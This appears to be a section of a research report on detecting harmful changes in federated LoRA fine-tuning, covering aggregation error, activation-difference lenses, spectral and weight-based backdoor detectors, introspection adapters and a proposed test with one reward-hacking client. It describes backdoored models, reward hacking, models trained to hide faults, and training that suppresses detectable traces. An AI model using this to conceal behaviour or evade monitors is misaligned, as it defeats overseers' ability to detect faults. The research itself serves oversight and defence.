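Averaging the LoRA factors *B* and *A* separately, instead of averaging their products, can erase an update. Suppose one client ends a round with *B* = *A* = 1 and another with *B* = *A* = −1. Both clients have learned the same update, *BA* = 1, so the correct average is 1. But the averaged factors are both 0, so the update in the global adapter is also 0.

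Infinitely many pairs of adapter factors give the same product, so *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form before analyzing it. A server should likewise compare products rather than raw factors.

Real clients rarely end up this far apart, because they normally start each round from the same *B* and *A*. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, show that the error depends on how much the clients' changes differ. If client *i* has weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and changes the factors by Δ*B*<sub>i</sub> and Δ*A*<sub>i</sub>, the correct average exceeds the product of the averaged factors by

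$$\sum_i w_i\,\Delta B_i\,\Delta A_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta A_i\Big)$$

The error also tends to grow when clients train for more steps between rounds.

Several methods avoid or reduce the error, and they leave the server with different things to inspect:

| Method | How it deals with the error | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | Clients freeze *A* and train only *B* | The adapter is the exact average |
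| RoLoRA | Clients train *A* in one round and *B* in the next | The adapter is the exact average |
| CFLoRA | For each column of *B* and matching row of *A*, clients train one and freeze the other | The adapter is the exact average |
| FLoRA | The server stacks the clients' factors | Exact, but ten rank-16 adapters become one of rank 160 |
| FlexLoRA | The server averages the products and keeps the strongest directions | Weak directions disappear |
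| FedEx-LoRA | The server adds the missing part to the base weights | The adapter alone is incomplete |

FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and CFLoRA suit secure aggregation because the server needs only sums of what the clients send. The other three, as designed, need each client's factors. With FedEx-LoRA, the server must also keep a copy of the original base weights, or it will miss the part of the training that it has moved into the base weights.

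Plain averaging can also add something that no client learned. With ten clients, the product of the averaged factors contains 100 terms, and 90 of them combine one client's *B* with another's *A*. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these combinations "chimeric". An odd pattern in the global adapter therefore may not come from any client's data. Users still receive it as part of the model, so the server should inspect the adapter it sends out, including these errors.

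### Turning activation differences into words

The Activation Difference Lens needs only the base model, the fine-tuned model and some public text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text.

The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of general text and records their middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. It subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences at each position. To turn an average difference into words, it inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and lists the tokens to which the model then assigns the highest probability. It also adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as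 that model generates text. This technique, called steering, exaggerates what the training taught.

One test model developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Its list of tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee".

The method was tested on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which had been trained to state false facts, give bad advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats. An agent based on GPT-5 was given the token lists and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad training aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only prompt the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the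 models, compared with 1% for the second.

### What many varied clients would do to the trace

These traces probably come from overfitting. All the training examples shared a subject, so a model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about false facts, the traces weakened considerably. With equal amounts of both, the average score for the agents' descriptions fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Training on broad chat data left little or no trace.

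Federated training on people's varied questions is more like broad chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about one false fact. A single client among eleven that learns to hack its reward supplies only 9% of the training, whereas narrow documents made up a third of even the most diluted mixture that Minder and colleagues tried. The lens would therefore probably miss the hack, even if the global model had learned it. This is an inference, because Minder and colleagues mixed data within one run instead of averaging separately trained adapters.

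The lens should be better at finding what all clients have in common. But in a federation of hospitals, that would mostly be medicine, and the provider would learn nothing new from a list with "patient" and "dose". Padding is also common to many clients, but no particular word stands for it.

A detector trained on examples of the target behavior tolerates more dilution. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained adapters on ordinary instructions mixed with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. Their monitor, which reads activations while the model writes an answer, was trained using only adapters whose data contained either no hacking examples or only hacking examples. Its score still rose with the share of hacking examples in three model families, although it leveled off in one. At 5%, its F1 score,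 measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, was between 0.76 and 0.91. A server could run such a monitor on its own prompts, but it would need examples of the hack in advance.

### Spectral analysis of the weights

Spectral analysis examines the adapter without running the model. It splits the update into simple parts:

$$BA = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one input pattern, *v*<sub>j</sub>, and adds one direction, *u*<sub>j</sub>, to the output with strength σ<sub>j</sub>, called its singular value. If an adapter has two parts with strengths 3 and 1, the first accounts for 9/10 of the adapter's squared size.

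Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Another fourteen came from DPO with reversed preferences, eight for harmlessness and six for helpfulness. Paul made ten more without training, by writing a steering direction into the weights, and four were left over from a pilot study. Paul then gave a simple classifier the strengths of each adapter's components, the distribution of those strengths, and a measure of how closely the components' directions matched those of an average healthy adapter.

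The classifier separated the two DPO objectives perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier failed across methods. When trained to tell DPO adapters from healthy ones, it rated every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. However, the steered adapters made the model write gibberish, so they are a poor substitute for another working training method.

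The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test sets contained only two to five adapters per class. All the new DPO adapters shared a random seed, and those with the same objective differed mainly in the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000. A test adapter could therefore be nearly the same as one in the training set, just trained for more or fewer steps. The healthy adapters came from a different training method and had various seeds, so the classifier could have separated them from the DPO adapters by detecting the method or the seed. A few DPO adapters trained on the original, unreversed preferences would have ruled this out, but Paul made none. The comparison between the two DPO objectives avoids this problem, but it relied on five test adapters.

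Across 24 DPO and healthy adapters, the classifier's score correlated with compliance with harmful requests (rank correlation 0.72). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between two clusters. Healthy adapters scored near 0 and complied with 11% of the requests on average, while adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences scored near 1 and complied with 27%. But adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored near 1, and they complied with only 15%. A high score therefore indicates that an adapter was trained unusually, but not how harmful it is.

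In a federation, the server has the advantage of knowing the training method and choosing the initial adapter. It could therefore simulate healthy and faulty federations with the same method and seed, then compare the real adapter with the ones those simulations produce.

### Finding backdoors in weights

Similar classifiers can detect backdoors. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes each adapter with 20 numbers from a single layer. Its classifiers made no mistakes on 100 test adapters for each of three small models. But each classifier first needed 500 labeled adapters for its base model, and a federated server would have to simulate a whole federation to produce each one.

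Such results may not carry over to larger models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a weight statistic that detected backdoors perfectly in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but had an AUC of only 0.65 at 7 billion parameters. The random seed affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. A shared seed might reduce this problem in a federation.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several tools on the same backdoored models. One model brought up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret string. The paper's best weight-based method took the strongest directions in the weight change, estimated their effect on the model's output, and listed the matching words. "Whale" came first on that list and on the one produced by *Diff Mining* (2026), which lists the words whose scores the fine-tuned model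 raises most often on ordinary text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a version with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the secret string was absent. The weight-based method still ranked a whale word first, but Diff Mining ranked the highest whale word 8,582nd, and the Activation Difference Lens no longer found the trace. Something similar might happen in a federation without an attacker, if training at honest clients suppresses behavior learned from a faulty client on ordinary prompts.

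This method of reading the weights covers only the matrices that write a layer's results back into the model's main stream of activations, so it would detect nothing in an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices, as Paul's adapters do. The word lists are also hard to interpret without knowing the answer, since "whale" was followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". In another test, the backdoor switched off refusals, and the list contained refusal words. But with LoRA, those words ranked just as high for a harmless control model that had learned to refuse the same requests.

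In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a model in use by flagging any input whose activations align unusually closely with one of the strongest directions. This caught 93% to 100% of answers to prompts with a backdoor trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. A federated server could compute the directions from the global adapter and have clients count the flags on their own prompts. Nobody has tested this, but it would cover private prompts that the server's operator could not have anticipated.

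### Models that describe their own changes

Another approach is to train a model to describe what fine-tuning has changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,660 copies of a model to each mention one particular topic, but only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy name its topic when asked. On new copies, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, while guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. But this adapter was useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned.

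*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generalized the method by training on many kinds of behavior. It was tested on 56 models that had hidden faults and had learned not to admit them. An auditing agent with the introspection adapter identified the fault 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

They also tried it on a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The model admitted 16 of 52 such behaviors with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, the model never mentioned its general aim of pleasing reward models. A server could therefore learn about individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without finding out that they all come from reward hacking.

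The faults in these experiments were deliberate. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study changes closer to those that ordinary client data might cause. They collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models, many unrelated to safety, and measured how each had changed on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained an adapter to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapter also worked on new models and new categories.

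A federated server could train such an adapter once for its base model and use it after every round. The server can already run the safety prompts on the global model, so the adapter would mainly add speed and hints about what else to test. The server would need to confirm any hint with prompts, because the adapter's reports can be wrong. In one of Shenoy and colleagues' tests, about 16% of answers from models with other faults were false claims that the model was hiding its abilities. Small models may also give poorer descriptions, since accuracy on new behaviors rose from 38% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% with 14 billion.

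### Do these tools suit reinforcement learning?

Most of the test models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, which changes weights differently from preference training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that seven algorithms, including DPO and GRPO, changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Local training in Fed-GRPO's diagnostic run produced even sparser updates. Supervised fine-tuning changes most weights, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025).

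This sparsity doesn't carry over to LoRA adapters. If *B* is a column with entries 1 and 2 and *A* is a row with entries 3 and 4, the update *BA* has entries 3, 4, 6 and 8, so every weight changes. The finding matters mainly for federations that train all the weights, and even there averaging would make the update less sparse. If each of ten clients changed a random 10% of the weights, about 65% would change in the average, although clients with similar tasks would probably overlap more.

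A bigger concern for tools that read only the strongest directions is that the sparse changes were nearly full-rank, meaning they spread over almost as many directions as a matrix allows. If a change had 1,000 equally strong directions, the top 20 would contain only 2% of it. Rank counts even very weak directions, though, so some are probably much stronger than others. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also worked on models that had acquired their backdoors through reinforcement learning. These tools can therefore work after reinforcement learning, but success on supervised adapters doesn't show that they will.

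### One round's change or the total change

The server can inspect the change from the latest round or the total change since training began. To find the change from a single round, it should multiply the adapter's two factors before and after the round, then subtract the old product from the new one. If both factors rise from 1 to 2, the product rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3, but multiplying the changes in the two factors would give only 1.

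The change in one round shows when a problem began, and can reveal a problem that later training reverses. But it is small, and it also reflects which clients took part and any noise added for privacy. The total change over all rounds so far is better for detecting a fault that pushes the model in the same direction every round, because the effect accumulates faster than the noise. It also suits introspection adapters, which learn to describe differences from the original model.

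A narrow change can remain detectable even when the total change is large. Minder and colleagues had an agent compare pretrained models with versions that had gone through general chat training and then training on a set of false facts. The agent described the false facts about as well as when it compared the models from just before and just after the false-fact training. But that training came last and contained nothing else, whereas a faulty client's training is mixed with the other clients' in each round.

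If the server kept every global adapter, it could examine both kinds of change, as well as change over periods in between, such as the last ten rounds. At the 9 MB per adapter that Franklin measured, the adapters from 100 rounds would take up less than 1 GB.

### A test with one reward-hacking client

None of these tools has been tried on an adapter averaged from many clients. A direct test would add one reward-hacking client to 10, 100 and 1,000 honest ones. If all clients had equal weight, that client would supply about 9.1%, 1% and 0.1% of the average.

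Every client would hold 500 public preference pairs labeled by a gold model, and all clients would take part in each of 20 rounds of DPO. The faulty client's labels would favor answers that open by praising the question. In a second version of the experiment, they would favor longer answers, a preference that no particular word would reveal. In control runs, a client with the same prompts and answers but correct labels would replace the faulty one, so that a tool could not succeed just by recognizing the subject of that client's data. The adapters should cover all the main matrices, including those that the weight-based readout needs.

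With 20 control runs for each federation size, researchers could set each tool's alarm threshold to allow one false alarm in 20. The largest set of controls would require about 400,000 short local training runs. At ten seconds each, these would take about 1,100 hours on one graphics card. That is a reason to use a small model, though introspection adapters would be at a disadvantage with one.

After each round, the researchers would apply every tool to that round's change and to the total change, using both plain factor averaging and an exact method. They would also measure how often the global model shows the hack on held-out prompts like the faulty client's. Without that figure, they could not tell whether a tool had missed the hack or the hack was absent from the global model.

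With 10 honest clients, Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor might well succeed, since it responded to adapters trained with 5% and 10% hacking examples, but the Activation Difference Lens would probably fail. The case with 100 honest clients is the most worrying. Lelle needed only five poisoned examples among about 550 (0.9%) for a backdoor to work 58% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model. The weight statistic did little better than chance on that same model. If averaging adapters preserves a hack as well as pooling the data did, the global model could learn the hack without any of these tools detecting it. With 1,000 honest clients, the hack would probably not reach the global model, so finding nothing would be the correct result.
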